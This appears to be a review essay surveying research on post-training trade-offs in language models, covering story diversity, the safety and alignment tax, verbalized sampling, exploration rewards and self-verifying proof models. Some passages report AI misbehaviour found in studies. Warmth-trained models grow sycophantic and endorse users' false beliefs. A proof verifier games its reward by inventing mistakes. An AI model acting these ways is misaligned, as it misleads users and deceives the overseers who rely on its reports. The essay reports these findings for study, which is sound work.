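The algebra scores fit Yue and colleagues' account very well, because the model became far more reliable but solved no more problems than before when given sixteen attempts. The geometry scores don't fit it, and neither do Think's scores on MBPP, where the answers also became slightly more varied (from 0.084 to 0.089). The earlier versions might still catch up with more than sixteen attempts. But accuracy and variety can evidently rise together in a single stage of ordinary training, so the training claim holds for post-training as a whole but not for every step of it.

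### Flatter fiction

The Olmo 3 study compares models only with each other, so it can't show how much variety a good set of stories should have. *Narrative Flattening* (Li, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compares models with human writers. The researchers took stories from *The New Yorker*, a set of writing workshops and a self-publishing website, and cut each one off at four points between 40% and 90% of the way through. Four versions of a larger, 32-billion-parameter Olmo model then continued each story five times. The table gives the results for *The New Yorker*.

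| | Human authors | Base model | Fully trained model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentences that express conflict | 20% | 47% | 7.5% |
| Sentences that express surprise or curiosity | 21% | 33% | 13% |
| Emotionally neutral sentences | 29% | 13% | 45% |
| Unevenness of movement between topics | 0.105 | 0.096 | 0.081 |
| Variety of style across stories (human = 1) | 1 | 6.0 | 0.5 |

The base model is melodramatic and its style is inconsistent, while the trained model is calm and uniform. Conflict is 27 percentage points above the human level in the base model and about 12 below it in the trained model. These figures don't support Li and colleagues' claim that training leaves the emotional measures further from the human level than in the base model. On style, supervised fine-tuning alone brought variety to 0.84 of the human level, and DPO then cut it to about half. The human level lies between the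 two models, so more variety is not always better.

The trained model's average style moved further from that of *New Yorker* authors. It also responded less to the story it was continuing. Among human authors, the share of sentences expressing conflict, surprise or curiosity differed by 17.8 percentage points between the three sources, compared with 3.3 points in the trained model's continuations. Writers who ask for a literary story may therefore get much the same thing as those who ask for a popular one.

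No readers took part, so the study doesn't show that people find these continuations dull. The base model received only the story's opening, while the trained versions received an instruction in a chat format, which may account for part of the difference. In three other model families, the trained versions also expressed less emotion and moved more evenly between topics, although the effect on style was less consistent.

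### Whether a model can still do something else when asked

A model that gives the same answer by default may still give a different one on request. Supporters of a general model rely on this ability when they propose asking one model for bold ideas in one session and careful criticism in the next. Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026) tested whether training can weaken it too in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*

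Researchers used questions about everyday decisions in which two reasonable actions reflect opposing values, such as individual freedom and loyalty to a group. They trained GPT-4.1 mini, Llama-3.1 and Gemma-4 to favour one side, then asked each model to answer according to the other. The models soon chose the trained side on nearly all new questions when the prompt didn't specify a side. With more training, they also became worse at taking the opposite side on request, even on topics that the training had left out. This decline was worse when the penalty for drifting from the starting model was weaker, and it appeared later in free-form answers than in multiple-choice ones.

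The models may have been refusing the request, or they may have lost the ability to tell which answer fitted it. To find out, Dierking and colleagues asked them which of the two actions expressed a given value. When a model failed to take the requested side, it usually failed this test too. Extra training on these questions alone restored much of the lost ability, while the model's default answers stayed mostly the same.

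The experiment is deliberately extreme. Developers normally train a model towards many aims at once, and Dierking and colleagues do not claim that their set-up describes models in public use. The experiment also concerns values rather than creativity. But it shows that developers can't assume a model is able to follow an unusual request, and that they should test this ability separately from the variety of its default answers.

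### The case of GPT-5.2

Sam Altman admitted that OpenAI had neglected writing in GPT-5.2, a widely used model, in favour of reasoning and coding. According to Search Engine Journal, users had called the model's prose "unwieldy" and "hard to read", and Altman said, "I think we just screwed that up". He defended the priorities, explaining that OpenAI had "limited bandwidth", and hoped that later versions of GPT-5 would write much better than GPT-4.5. Tech Newsday's *Sam Altman admits GPT-5.2’s writing quality was “screwed up” by OpenAI* (2026) says that OpenAI deliberately traded writing quality for technical gains.

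Altman's account supports the neglect claim more than the other two senses of "trade-off", because he described a limit on what his staff could work on, not on what one model could do. But he has an interest in presenting the problem as easy to fix, and an outsider can't tell whether the work on coding also damaged the writing directly. The complaints were about clarity, so they aren't evidence that GPT-5.2's answers had become less varied.

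Wilkins, in *Sam Altman Says Oops, They Accidentally Made the New Version of ChatGPT*, raises the possibility that improving a model in one field will increasingly make it worse in others. He cites a reviewer who found that GPT-5.2 had a flatter tone and translated less well. It also contradicted itself and invented details when working with long documents. Those are failures of rigour, so this reviewer's experience doesn't show worse writing in return for more careful reasoning.

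If neglect was the cause, OpenAI should have been able to improve the writing without making the model worse at code. Reports suggest it did so with GPT-5.4. *GPT-5.4 is a substantial upgrade*, a review on the forum LessWrong, describes the model as clearly good at coding and says many users found its writing much improved. TechRadar reported Altman's praise in *Sam Altman says GPT-5.4 is his 'favorite model to talk to'*, though OpenAI still acknowledged weaknesses in the model's design taste, grasp of real-world context and completion of tasks.

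These are impressions rather than measurements, and Altman is hardly a neutral judge. Help Net Security's *GPT-6 Sol and Luna arrive with 50% lower API prices* (2026) reports that the two models, which OpenAI released in September 2026, give slightly shorter answers in technical and coding conversations, with less jargon and fewer unusual turns of phrase. That is probably an improvement for someone fixing a program, but a novelist might want more unusual turns of phrase. A novelist would also need to know whether a model's tenth story differs from its first, which none of these reports measured.

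## Whether training for helpful, honest and harmless behaviour costs other abilities

OpenAI's work on reasoning and coding left GPT-5.2 with poor prose. Training a model to be helpful, honest and harmless might similarly weaken other abilities. These three aims can also conflict. In their position paper on these aims, Huang and colleagues give the example of someone who asks about a weakness in a computer system. That person may want to repair the system or attack it, so a detailed answer is helpful but may do harm. Huang and colleagues propose that developers decide for each setting which aim comes first.

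### The alignment tax

InstructGPT, an assistant that OpenAI trained with RLHF, is an early and well-known case. According to the history in Canale (2026), *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws*, RLHF lowered the model's scores on some public language tests, a loss known as an alignment tax. Mixing some of the original text-prediction training into RLHF greatly reduced that loss, according to the same history.

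Later work found that the effect on ability depends on the model's size. In Anthropic's *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, RLHF made models with fewer than about 10 billion parameters less capable, but it raised the scores of models with 13 and 52 billion parameters on tests that gave no worked examples in the prompt. Askell and colleagues had earlier found that merely instructing a large model to be helpful, honest and harmless reduced its ability only slightly, although on one word-prediction test the loss didn't depend on model size.

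A model's average score can rise even as some of its abilities get worse. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) describes a study by Lin and colleagues in which RLHF made models worse at translation, reading comprehension and answering questions. The best remedy they tried was model merging, which combines the weights of different versions of a model, such as those from before and after training. It reduced the losses but did not eliminate them.

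### Reasoning models and the safety tax

In 2025, researchers turned to reasoning models, which write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer. In *Safety Tax*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained one such model, s1.1-32B, on 1,000 harmful questions paired with refusals. They used two sets of examples. In DirectRefusal, the same short thought precedes every refusal, while SafeChain includes long reasoning about each request. The table shows the percentage of test problems solved and the percentage of harmful questions that received a harmful answer.

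| | Competition mathematics (AIME24) | Graduate-level science (GPQA) | Mathematics (MATH500) | Average | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reasoning training | 16.7 | 40.4 | 65.2 | 40.8 | 16.7 |
| After reasoning training | 40.0 | 58.6 | 91.6 | 63.4 | 60.4 |
| Then trained on DirectRefusal | 13.3 | 35.4 | 48.8 | 32.5 | 0.8 |
| Then trained on SafeChain | 30.0 | 51.5 | 87.4 | 56.3 | 30.8 |

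Learning to reason had made the model much less safe. DirectRefusal almost eliminated harmful answers, but it left the model worse at these problems than before it learned to reason. SafeChain cost it only seven points but still left it giving harmful answers to almost a third of the harmful questions. (AIME24 has only thirty problems, so SafeChain's ten-point fall there amounts to three problems.)

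Huang and colleagues describe the trade-off as seemingly unavoidable when safety training follows reasoning training, but their results for two other models suggest that the choice of training examples matters a great deal. After training on the SafeChain examples, a model called LIMO lost eight points on GPQA and became no safer. A DeepSeek model lost only one point, perhaps because a related DeepSeek model had generated the examples, but its harmful answers fell by less than nine points.

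Xie, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models*, tested this idea on the smaller s1.1-7B. They had the model restate each example's reasoning and refusal in its own words, then trained it on these versions. Before any safety training, the model averaged 57.8% on four reasoning tests and gave safe answers to 38.3% of harmful requests.

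| Examples | Reasoning score, original examples | Reasoning score, restated examples | Share of the loss recovered (calculated) | Safe answers, original and restated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DirectRefusal | 18.5% | 48.7% | 77% | 99.5% and 96.3% |
| STAR-1 | 40.7% | 44.1% | 20% | 98.4% and 98.1% |
| R1-ACT | 21.1% | 42.3% | 58% | 98.4% and 98.4% |

Much of the loss in ability therefore came from training the model to imitate unfamiliar text, not from refusing itself. The scores may also reflect more than reasoning, because the tests allowed at most 5,000 tokens for thinking and answering, and the reasoning model, s1.1-7B, may have run out on some questions. Even before safety training, it scored 28.7% on MMLU-Pro, which covers fourteen subjects, while an ordinary Qwen assistant of the same size scored 57.4%.

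Xie and colleagues also found that ten examples were enough to teach the model to refuse effectively, which suggests that it could already recognise many harmful requests. If so, safety training may need to change very little in the network. Xue and Mirzasoleiman (2025), in *LoRA is All You Need for Safety Alignment of Reasoning LLMs*, tested this with low-rank adaptation (LoRA). This method freezes the existing weights *W* and learns only a small correction:

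$$W' = W + \frac{\alpha}{r}BA,$$

where *B* has *r* columns, *A* has *r* rows and α is a scaling factor. A table of 5,000 by 5,000 weights has 25 million entries, but with *r* = 1 the correction has only 10,000 adjustable numbers.

Xue and Mirzasoleiman trained models of 7, 8 and 14 billion parameters on DirectRefusal, the examples that had done the most damage in the original study. With *r* = 1, the models became about as safe as with full training and kept nearly all their reasoning ability. The same examples can thus weaken reasoning a lot or hardly at all, depending on how the developer trains the model. But Xue and Mirzasoleiman didn't test deliberate attempts to get round the refusals. The method also failed when they applied it to an ordinary assistant instead of a reasoning model. They theorise that it works only when the new behaviour is simple and the ability to be protected is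 complex.

Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SAVeR²*, claim to eliminate the tax altogether by practising safety and reasoning at the same time. At each step, let *s* be the change to the weights that would most improve safety, and *r* the change that would most improve reasoning. If the two conflict ($s \cdot r < 0$), the method replaces *s* with

$$s - \frac{s \cdot r}{\lVert r \rVert^2}\, r,$$

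which removes the part of *s* that works against *r*. For example, if *r* is (1, 0) and *s* is (−3, 4), the safety change becomes (0, 4).

Sun and colleagues report better safety and no loss of general reasoning in models from 1.5 to 671 billion parameters. Their mathematical guarantee is narrower than their claim. It holds only approximately, for small steps, and covers only the abilities that the reasoning problems exercise. Those problems are in mathematics, code and other subjects with checkable answers, so a model could still become worse at writing stories. Sun and colleagues also define the tax as the fall from the model's starting score, so it would be zero if safety training lowered a mathematics score by five points and extra practice on reasoning problems raised it by five.

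The 2025 survey defines the safety tax as a loss that safety training will "inevitably" cause. That word is hard to defend, because having the model restate its training examples can shrink the loss from 39 points to 9. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of how researchers test models for safety, instead recommends measuring safety and usefulness together. That seems better, since both the loss and the safety gained vary so much between methods.

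### Fewer false statements and more invention

Honesty might seem to limit creativity, since both a false claim and a new idea can come from an unusual association. Banerjee, Wangsajaya and colleagues (2025), in *Does Less Hallucination Mean Less Creativity?*, expected methods that reduce hallucination to make models less creative. They tested three, all of which act while the model is answering and leave its weights alone:

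- Chain of Verification. The model drafts an answer, writes questions that would expose mistakes in it, answers them and revises the draft.
- Decoding by Contrasting Layers (DoLa). A language model processes text in a series of layers, and DoLa favours tokens that become more likely between an early layer and the last. Suppose an early layer gives "Sydney" 50% and "Canberra" 10% as the capital of Australia, and the last layer gives them 50% and 40%. DoLa chooses "Canberra", because its probability has quadrupled.
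- Retrieval. A search program finds relevant documents and adds them to the prompt.

Models with between 1 and 70 billion parameters wrote programs under a growing list of restrictions, and three of the models also wrote stories. For programs, "divergent" creativity was the share of a solution's techniques that appeared in none of about thirty human solutions. For stories, it was the variety of short phrases. The table shows the change in these scores relative to the same model without the method.

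| | Programs | Stories |
|---|---|---|
| Chain of Verification | Up to +12.5% for the smallest model, +2% to +4% for two others, −3% to +2% for a fourth | +2% to +8% |
| DoLa | Mostly −2.5% to −0.5% | About −8% for the smallest model, −2% to −3% for the others |
| Retrieval | −5% to +3% | Not tested |

A method that makes a model more truthful need not make it less inventive. Chain of Verification, which is meant to make models more truthful, mostly made them more inventive, possibly because checking a draft leads the model to consider other approaches. DoLa may have the opposite effect because it discounts early layers, which Banerjee and colleagues found to be the best predictors of creative output. They also raised divergent creativity in several models, without making the solutions less correct, by strengthening the layers most closely linked to creativity and weakening those least linked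 to it.

The experiment is good evidence against the idea that a single setting controls both truthfulness and creativity, but weak evidence that a model can become more truthful and more inventive at once. The team measured only creativity and relied on earlier studies for the claim that the three methods reduce hallucination. Most of the effects are small. A 5% rise, for example, takes a score from 0.40 to only 0.42. The program measure rewards unusual techniques even when the program fails. The story measure captures wording but not meaning, and the two can move in opposite directions, as they did in Olmo 3. The retrieval result may reflect a poor match between the coding tutorials in its library and programming problems written as short stories.

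### Warm models make more mistakes

Many developers want their assistants to be friendly as well as useful. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher tested how training models to be warm affects their accuracy. The latest version of their study, *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, appeared in *Nature* in April 2026. A 2025 preprint had a firmer title, *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable and more sycophantic*.

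Researchers took 3,667 chatbot replies from real conversations and instructed GPT-4o to make each one sound warmer without changing the facts. They then trained five models on the rewritten replies, ranging from a Llama model with 8 billion parameters to GPT-4o. Both the original and the warm versions answered questions on general knowledge, medicine, popular misconceptions and conspiracy theories. Some questions also mentioned the user's feelings or stated a mistaken belief, such as "What is the capital of France? I think the answer is London."

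| Question | Extra wrong answers from warm models (percentage points, average) |
|---|---|
| Alone | 7.4 |
| With a sign that the user admires or defers to the model | 5.2 |
| With a sign that the user is sad | 11.9 |
| With a mistaken belief | 11.0 |
| With a mistaken belief and an emotion | 12.1 |

The abstract reports a rise of 10 to 30 points, which is larger than most of these averages. Even 7.4 points is a lot for models that originally got 4% to 35% of the questions wrong, depending on the task.

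Ibrahim and colleagues checked several other explanations. Warm models wrote shorter replies, but a difference of 7.0 points remained after allowing for length. Training three of the models on the same conversations in a cold, blunt style changed their error rates by anything from a 3-point rise to a 13-point fall, so fine-tuning alone did not cause the problem. The warm models refused harmful requests as often as before and did about as well on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, so those tests alone would not have revealed most of the damage. The exception was the smallest model, which lost 8.6 points on one of the standard tests.

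The rewritten replies were meant to contain the same facts as the originals, so the models probably learned more from the warm tone than how to sound warm. People often avoid contradicting someone they want to comfort, and a model trained on human writing may connect kindness with agreement. Just telling models to be warm had a similar but weaker and less consistent effect.

A warm but wrong answer about medicine doesn't help anyone, though, so honesty conflicts with pleasing the user rather than with being helpful. Developers may be able to avoid this conflict by training models on examples of warm but honest disagreement, such as a skilled therapist's replies, although Ibrahim and colleagues did not test this. Using a separate, warmer model for emotional support could make matters worse, since sad users would then be talking to the model most likely to mislead them.

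### Villains and imaginative range

A murderer in a novel has to say things that an assistant should never say to a user on its own behalf. Training a model to avoid cruel or offensive text might make its villains less convincing, unless it also learns to distinguish depicting cruelty from being cruel. The fully trained Olmo model wrote stories with less conflict than human authors do, and Dierking and colleagues' models became worse at taking the side their training had discouraged, but neither study tested how well models write villains. Since Dierking and colleagues could restore much of that ability, a developer may be able to keep a model harmless by default and still have it write a convincing murderer.

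*Rethinking the Evaluation of Alignment Methods* (Janiak, Moska and colleagues, 2025) compared four methods of preference training on a small Llama model, all using a mixture of general instructions and safety examples. By one measure, answers generally varied less in meaning than after supervised fine-tuning alone, although an average of three measures showed little difference between the methods. Because the training data were mixed, it is impossible to tell how much of the loss of variety came from the safety examples. One of the four methods, DPO, was among the best for both safety and factual accuracy, so those two aims did not conflict.

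A model's imagination can also narrow in ways unrelated to refusals. Rios-Sialer (2026), in *The Homogenization Problem in LLMs*, asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for a love story about a nurse, and it usually made the nurse a woman with a male partner. Even when the story began with the nurse and "his partner", the model sometimes twisted the plot to make the nurse female. Rios-Sialer argues that such habits begin with the training text and that aligning the model narrows its output further. The experiment didn't test a base model, so it can't separate the two causes.

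Huang and colleagues suggest in a position paper that creative work should put helpfulness first and treat harmlessness only as an outer limit. That would suit novelists, but someone who wants working instructions for a poison can ask for them as a scene in a thriller. A separate model for fiction would have to detect this trick, just as a general model must.

### A separate expert for each aim

One way to reduce the conflict is to give each aim its own part of the network. Kashyap, Dras and Naseem (2025), in *Too Helpful, Too Harmless, Too Honest or Just Right?*, present TrinityX, which contains three separately trained experts for helpfulness, harmlessness and honesty. A router weights the experts according to the task and combines their signals. Kashyap et al. report improvements over strong alternatives of 32.5% in how often judges preferred TrinityX's answers, 33.9% in safety and 28.4%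 in truthfulness.

They argue that earlier mixture-of-experts designs work poorly for this purpose because their routers are badly calibrated. For example, if someone cheerfully asks whether two medicines are safe to take together, a router that responds to the tone might rely on the helpfulness expert when a good answer depends mainly on the honesty expert.

The same team built on this work in *When the Model Said 'No Comment', We Knew Helpfulness Was Dead* (Kashyap, Dras and Naseem, 2026). They use the name "Axis Collapse" for the combined problem in which training for one aim makes the model forget another and the router then sends requests to the wrong expert. Their new system, AlignX, first extracts features for each aim and then uses a recalibrated router. They report a 171.5% rise in win rate, a 110.1% rise in a combined score for truthful and informative answers, and 4.3% fewer safety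 violations across four language models.

The percentages are hard to interpret without the starting scores, because a rise of 171.5% could take a win rate from 20% to 54% or from 2% to 5%. Both evaluations also use a separate benchmark for each aim: Alpaca for helpfulness, BeaverTails for harmlessness and TruthfulQA for honesty. A router could therefore do well by recognising the kind of question, without resolving any conflict between the aims. A better test would score each answer on all three aims, using questions where the aims conflict.

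If the gains are real, they are evidence for using specialised parts within one network rather than separate models. The experts in TrinityX contribute to a shared internal representation, so the system can combine their strengths in a single answer. Separate models would need another way to combine their strengths, and would have the same routing problem.

### From small models to large ones

Most of these experiments used models much smaller than the leading commercial ones, which also go through longer and more varied training. An effect found in small models can even reverse in larger ones, as Anthropic's early RLHF results showed. The damage from training for warmth looks more general, because it appeared in all five models, including GPT-4o. A remedy such as LoRA, which failed on ordinary assistants of similar size, needs testing on each new kind of model before anyone relies on it.

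Canale measured how the computing power needed to correct a fault changes with model size, using Qwen models from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. In a model ten times larger, correcting false answers took about 11% less computing power, while correcting a stated willingness to behave in risky ways took three times as much. Correcting sycophancy took an estimated nearly eight times as much, but the estimate was too uncertain to show whether the computing power needed grows more slowly than model size. Canale makes no claim about today's leading models.

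Canale also proves that extrapolating from small models can underestimate the total effort when it comes from faults that grow at different rates. Suppose the effort for a model with *N* billion parameters is $100N^{0.5} + N^{1.5}$. At one billion parameters, the first term accounts for almost all of the effort, and the total grows roughly as $N^{0.51}$. Extending that trend to 100 billion parameters predicts an effort of about 1,060, but the formula gives 2,000, so a developer who had tested only small models would have planned for about half of the work.

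## How far one model can be made both creative and rigorous

Several research teams have tried to restore variety to a model's output, or to teach the model to check its own work, without adding a second model. Some of their methods only trade quality for variety, as raising the temperature does. Others achieve a better combination of the two than that trade-off allows, for example by making a model's stories more varied without making them worse. To show that a method does this, a study has to measure both quality and variety and compare the method with simpler ways of getting more variety.

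### Asking for several answers at once

The easiest method is to change the prompt. In *Verbalized Sampling*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) ask a model for five jokes about coffee instead of one, along with the probability of each. A user can also ask only for unlikely answers, such as those with a probability below 10%.

The method comes with a theory of why variety disappears. Zhang and colleagues blame the people who compare answers for preference training, because people tend to prefer familiar text. In their model, the reward for an answer *y* is

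$$r(y) = r_{\mathrm{true}}(y) + \alpha \log p_{\mathrm{ref}}(y),$$

where $r_{\mathrm{true}}$ is the answer's real quality, $p_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is its probability under the base model (a stand-in for familiarity) and α is the strength of the bias. They tested this on 6,874 pairs of answers that raters had marked as equally correct. The raters still tended to find the more familiar answer more helpful, with α at 0.57 or 0.65 depending on the base model.

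With this reward, the optimum of reinforcement learning becomes

$$p^*(y) \propto p_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)^{1+\alpha/\beta}\; e^{r_{\mathrm{true}}(y)/\beta},$$

where β is again the strength of the penalty for drifting from the starting model. If α is 0.5 and β is 0.1, the exponent is 6, and a ratio of five to three between two equally good answers becomes 21 to one instead of staying the same. Collecting more ratings doesn't help, because a perfect estimate of what raters like includes their taste for the familiar, as *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) points out.

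But this bias can't be the main cause in every model. In Zhang and colleagues' own test of Tulu-70B, the embedding distance between poems fell from 45.4% in the base model to 20.8% after supervised fine-tuning, and then to 10.8% after DPO. About 70% of the loss came before preference training. Supervised fine-tuning doesn't have to make a model's output less varied, though. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* reports that models can be too uniform or too varied, depending on the model and the data, and that fine-tuning can bring them closer to the desired variety in both cases.

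Whatever the cause, verbalized sampling recovers much of the lost variety. After DPO, Tulu-70B kept 67% of the base model's variety with this prompt, compared with 24% when asked for one poem at a time. Across several models, the method made creative writing 1.6 to 2.1 times as varied.

| | One at a time | Plain list | List with probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poems | 1.90 | 2.07 | 2.39 |
| Stories | 2.74 | 2.76 | 3.06 |
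| Jokes | 1.83 | 2.93 | 3.01 |

For jokes, nearly all of the gain from verbalized sampling comes from asking for a list. Asking for probabilities matters more for poems and stories. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) found little benefit from asking for probabilities on simple questions with many correct answers. GPT-4o covered 93% of the possible answers when asked for up to 100 in a plain list, compared with 78% when given the original verbalized sampling prompt.

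A list helps because a model may be able to describe a spread of answers that it can't produce one at a time. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) asked models to choose evenly between options, and more than 94% of the calls returned the same one. In some cases, the preferred option was more than a million times as likely as the alternative, a gap of over 14 in natural-log probability. Even at a temperature of 2, it would be about 1,100 times as likely.

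Verbalized sampling does seem to improve the trade-off between variety and quality in poems. On GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, it gave a better combination of the two than either alternative at temperatures from 0.4 to 1.4, although another language model judged quality. The basic version lowered quality somewhat, but less so in larger models, and asking the larger models to reason first raised both variety and quality. Zhang and colleagues also tested Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude 4 Sonnet and OpenAI's o3, so this is one of the few methods demonstrated on leading commercial models, though only those of 2025.

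### Preference training that rewards difference

Developers can also change the training itself. In *Modifying Large Language Model Post-Training for Diverse Creative Writing*, Chung, Padmakumar and colleagues (2025) add a measure of "deviation" to preference training. Deviation is how much an answer differs from the other answers to the same prompt. The model then learns more from good answers that are also rare. If training weights two preferred stories by their deviations of 0.8 and 0.2, the first has four times the influence of the second.

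Models trained with Midjourney's method wrote texts that were 23% more diverse, while a quality score based on Reddit fell by 5%, according to The Decoder's *Midjourney develops new method to improve LLMs creative writing range*. One prompt began, "Why are you shaking, my love? You're king now." GPT-4o mostly wrote about nervous new rulers, while a small Llama model trained with the method wrote about bear princes and set a supernatural story underwater. This is a favourable trade of quality for variety. However, the figures don't compare the method with a higher temperature or a better prompt, so they don't show that it raised the limit on how varied a model's writing can be at a given quality.

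The survey *Alignment Tuning for Large Language Models* (2026) describes two other ways to build in variety. One method selects rare but good answers as training examples, and another rewards novelty and surprise as well as usefulness. *Post-training Large Language Models for Diverse High-Quality Responses* (Chen, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) scores answers as a set, using the determinant of a table of their similarities. For two answers with similarity *s*, the determinant is $1 - s^2$, so it falls from 0.96 when *s* is 0.2 to 0.19 when *s* is 0.9.

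A model can score well on such measures and still repeat itself in ways a reader would notice. *Rethinking Post-training Diversity Collapse* (2026) found that the emotional arcs and openings of stories still became more uniform in a model trained with methods meant to preserve diversity. Training for variety may therefore mainly improve the kind of variety the developer measures.

### A switch between two ways of writing

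Sahu, Bansal and Stengel-Eskin (2026), in *CreativeInstruct*, teach one model to imitate BACo, a system in which a base model and its assistant version take turns within a sentence. The assistant writes the punctuation and any word where the choice is fairly clear, and the base model writes the word when many are plausible. Yang (2026), in *Beyond Surface Alignment*, presents BACo as a way round the "steep trade-off" that single models face when users raise the temperature.

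Sahu and colleagues used such teams to write 12,000 answers to 4,000 writing prompts. They put markers around the passages that came from the base model, then fine-tuned the assistant on the marked text. The new model inserts the markers itself as it writes, so it determines where its writing becomes more adventurous, and the base model no longer has to be run.

The table compares each assistant before and after this training. The second column gives the effective number of distinct stories (the Vendi score). For the third column, a language model reduced each story to its events and characters, then estimated how much of one plot would have to change to produce another.

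| | Distinct stories | Difference in plot | Relevance to the prompt (1–5) | Writing quality (1–10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2.9 to 4.7 | 0.37 to 0.55 | 4.0 to 3.4 | 5.9 to 6.7 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 2.7 to 4.2 | 0.44 to 0.52 | 4.3 to 3.8 | 6.2 to 6.4 |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 2.4 to 3.4 | 0.42 to 0.48 | 4.9 to 4.3 | 5.8 to 6.3 |
| Qwen3 8B | 3.3 to 3.9 | 0.45 to 0.50 | 3.4 to 3.0 | 6.6 to 6.9 |
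| Qwen3 32B | 2.5 to 3.3 | 0.47 to 0.48 | 4.8 to 4.0 | 7.4 to 6.3 |

Variety rose in all five models, but the stories also became less relevant and less coherent in all five. Stories that wander away from the prompt will differ more from each other, so some of the extra variety may be of little use to the person who wrote the prompt. The model with the highest writing quality at the start, Qwen3 32B, gained the least in plot and was the only one to lose writing quality. (Its training examples came from an older model, because its own base version isn't public, and this may have hurt.)

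The markers seem to help. Models trained on the same text without them wrote less coherently and scored lower for writing quality in every case. The trained models were also generally more varied than BACo. However, on Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B, BACo's stories were more similar to one another than the ordinary assistant's, which weakens this evidence for using one model instead of two.

Three human judges found the Llama model's stories more creative than the original assistant's in 70.3% of comparisons. They preferred its stories for diversity in 57.4%, but with so few comparisons this could easily be chance. The judges disagreed so much about quality that Sahu and colleagues left those ratings out. *CreativeInstruct* offers a better trade-off than many methods, but it doesn't clearly raise the limit on how creative and rigorous one model can be, and it hasn't been shown to work on a frontier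 model.

Sahu and colleagues also started reinforcement learning on mathematics from the trained Qwen3 8B. On AMC, a set of competition problems, its accuracy rose from 42.8% to 47.8%, while the ordinary assistant's rose from 43.2% to 43.8%. On the MATH set, both gained exactly 3.5 points, so the creative model's lead was the same as before. The AMC result suggests that variety can help a model learn to be accurate. But Sahu and colleagues did not test a model fine-tuned on the same text without markers, so the extra text might also explain the result.

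### Exploration in reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning on checkable answers can reduce the variety of a model's answers even on problems it has never solved, although the standard method has nothing to reinforce when every attempt fails. Song, Kempe and Munos (2025), in *Outcome-based Exploration for LLM Reasoning*, explain that when a model concentrates on one answer to each problem it can solve, the loss of variety carries over to the problems it can't. By the end of training, the model had solved fewer of its training problems than the base model did with the same number of attempts.

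Their remedy is to reward the model for final answers that it has rarely given. Mathematical problems make this practical, as models gave fewer than fifty different final answers to each on average. If the model has already given an answer *N* times, the bonus is

$$\min\left(1, \sqrt{1/N}\right),$$

which is 1 for the first time, 0.5 for the fourth and 0.1 for the hundredth. This helped models solve more training problems but did not reliably improve their scores on new ones. Song and colleagues suspect that the bonus sends the model back to wrong answers that it has already ruled out.

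They therefore subtract a constant from the bonus. With a constant of 0.5, an answer earns a positive bonus until its fourth appearance and a penalty after that. If every attempt in a batch is correct, they set the bonus to zero, because otherwise the model would lose reward for being right. Another version penalises answers that repeat within the current batch, to keep the finished model varied rather than to help it explore during training.

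Both versions beat ordinary reinforcement learning on competition mathematics at nearly every number of attempts from 1 to 32. They improve both accuracy and the range of problems a model can solve, so the method does move the limit. The evidence comes from two small models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B. The method rewards different final answers, and most problems have only one correct answer, so it keeps a model searching but doesn't reward a second, more elegant proof of the same result.

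### Learning more than the next token

These methods all repair models that have learned to predict one token at a time. Nagarajan, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Roll the dice & look before you leap*, argue that learning this way makes some creative tasks harder. Their example is the pun "What kind of shoes do spies wear? Sneakers." The writer has to think of "sneakers" before writing "shoes" and "spies", although that word comes last.

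The paper uses four small symbolic tasks with the same structure. In one, the model learns a network in which each parent has several children, and must produce two children followed by the parent they share. Because the children come first, the model has to choose a parent before it writes anything. If the parent came first, it could pick any parent and then any two of its children. Another task asks for three points that are all connected to each other, and the other two ask for lists of links that form a circle or a line when rearranged.

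A program can check every output, so Nagarajan and colleagues can measure originality exactly. Their score is the share of outputs that are valid, absent from the training data and not repeats of other outputs. Suppose a model produces 1,000 outputs, of which 600 are valid. If 200 of those are copies from the training data and 150 of the other 400 are repeats, 250 remain and the score is 0.25.

Next-token training does poorly because each prediction depends mostly on local patterns, while the plan is visible only in the sequence as a whole. Models trained this way memorised more of their training examples and produced fewer original ones. Two alternatives did better. In teacherless training, a model predicts several tokens without seeing the correct tokens before them, so it can't use those as clues. A diffusion model starts with noise and refines the whole sequence together. Teacherless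 training improved a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model on all four tasks. Nagarajan and colleagues describe next-token training as using data inefficiently, so a model might still learn these tasks from enough examples.

They also tried a different source of randomness. Each training example begins with a random string, and after training the user supplies a new string for each output. The outputs then vary even when the model always picks the most likely token. This worked about as well as raising the temperature, and sometimes better. Their explanation is that a model which draws each word at random has to process many possible ideas at once, whereas a random string lets it develop just one.

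The score counts only outputs that are both valid and original, so these gains mean that one model can produce more such outputs on these tasks. The gains may not carry over to stories or research, because the tasks have fixed rules and a new output only recombines things the model has already seen. The experiments also don't test whether a frontier model, trained on far more text, has the same weakness.

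### A model that marks its own proofs

In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) trained a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek to write and judge proofs, so that they could reward sound reasoning and not only correct final answers. Before this training, when they asked the model to write a proof and assess it in the same answer, it tended to call the proof correct even when a separate checking model easily found mistakes. The researchers don't report how often this happened.

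Shao and colleagues first trained a verifier to mark proofs, using examples that mathematicians had marked as rigorous (1), sound with minor errors (0.5) or fatally flawed (0). The verifier earned more reward the closer its marks were to the mathematicians'. This left a loophole, because it could earn reward by giving a bad proof the right mark while reporting mistakes that weren't there. The researchers closed it by adding a second model, which checked whether the reported mistakes were real and whose scores counted towards the reward. The average quality score of the verifier's explanations rose from 0.85 to 0.96, but the second model also gave those scores.

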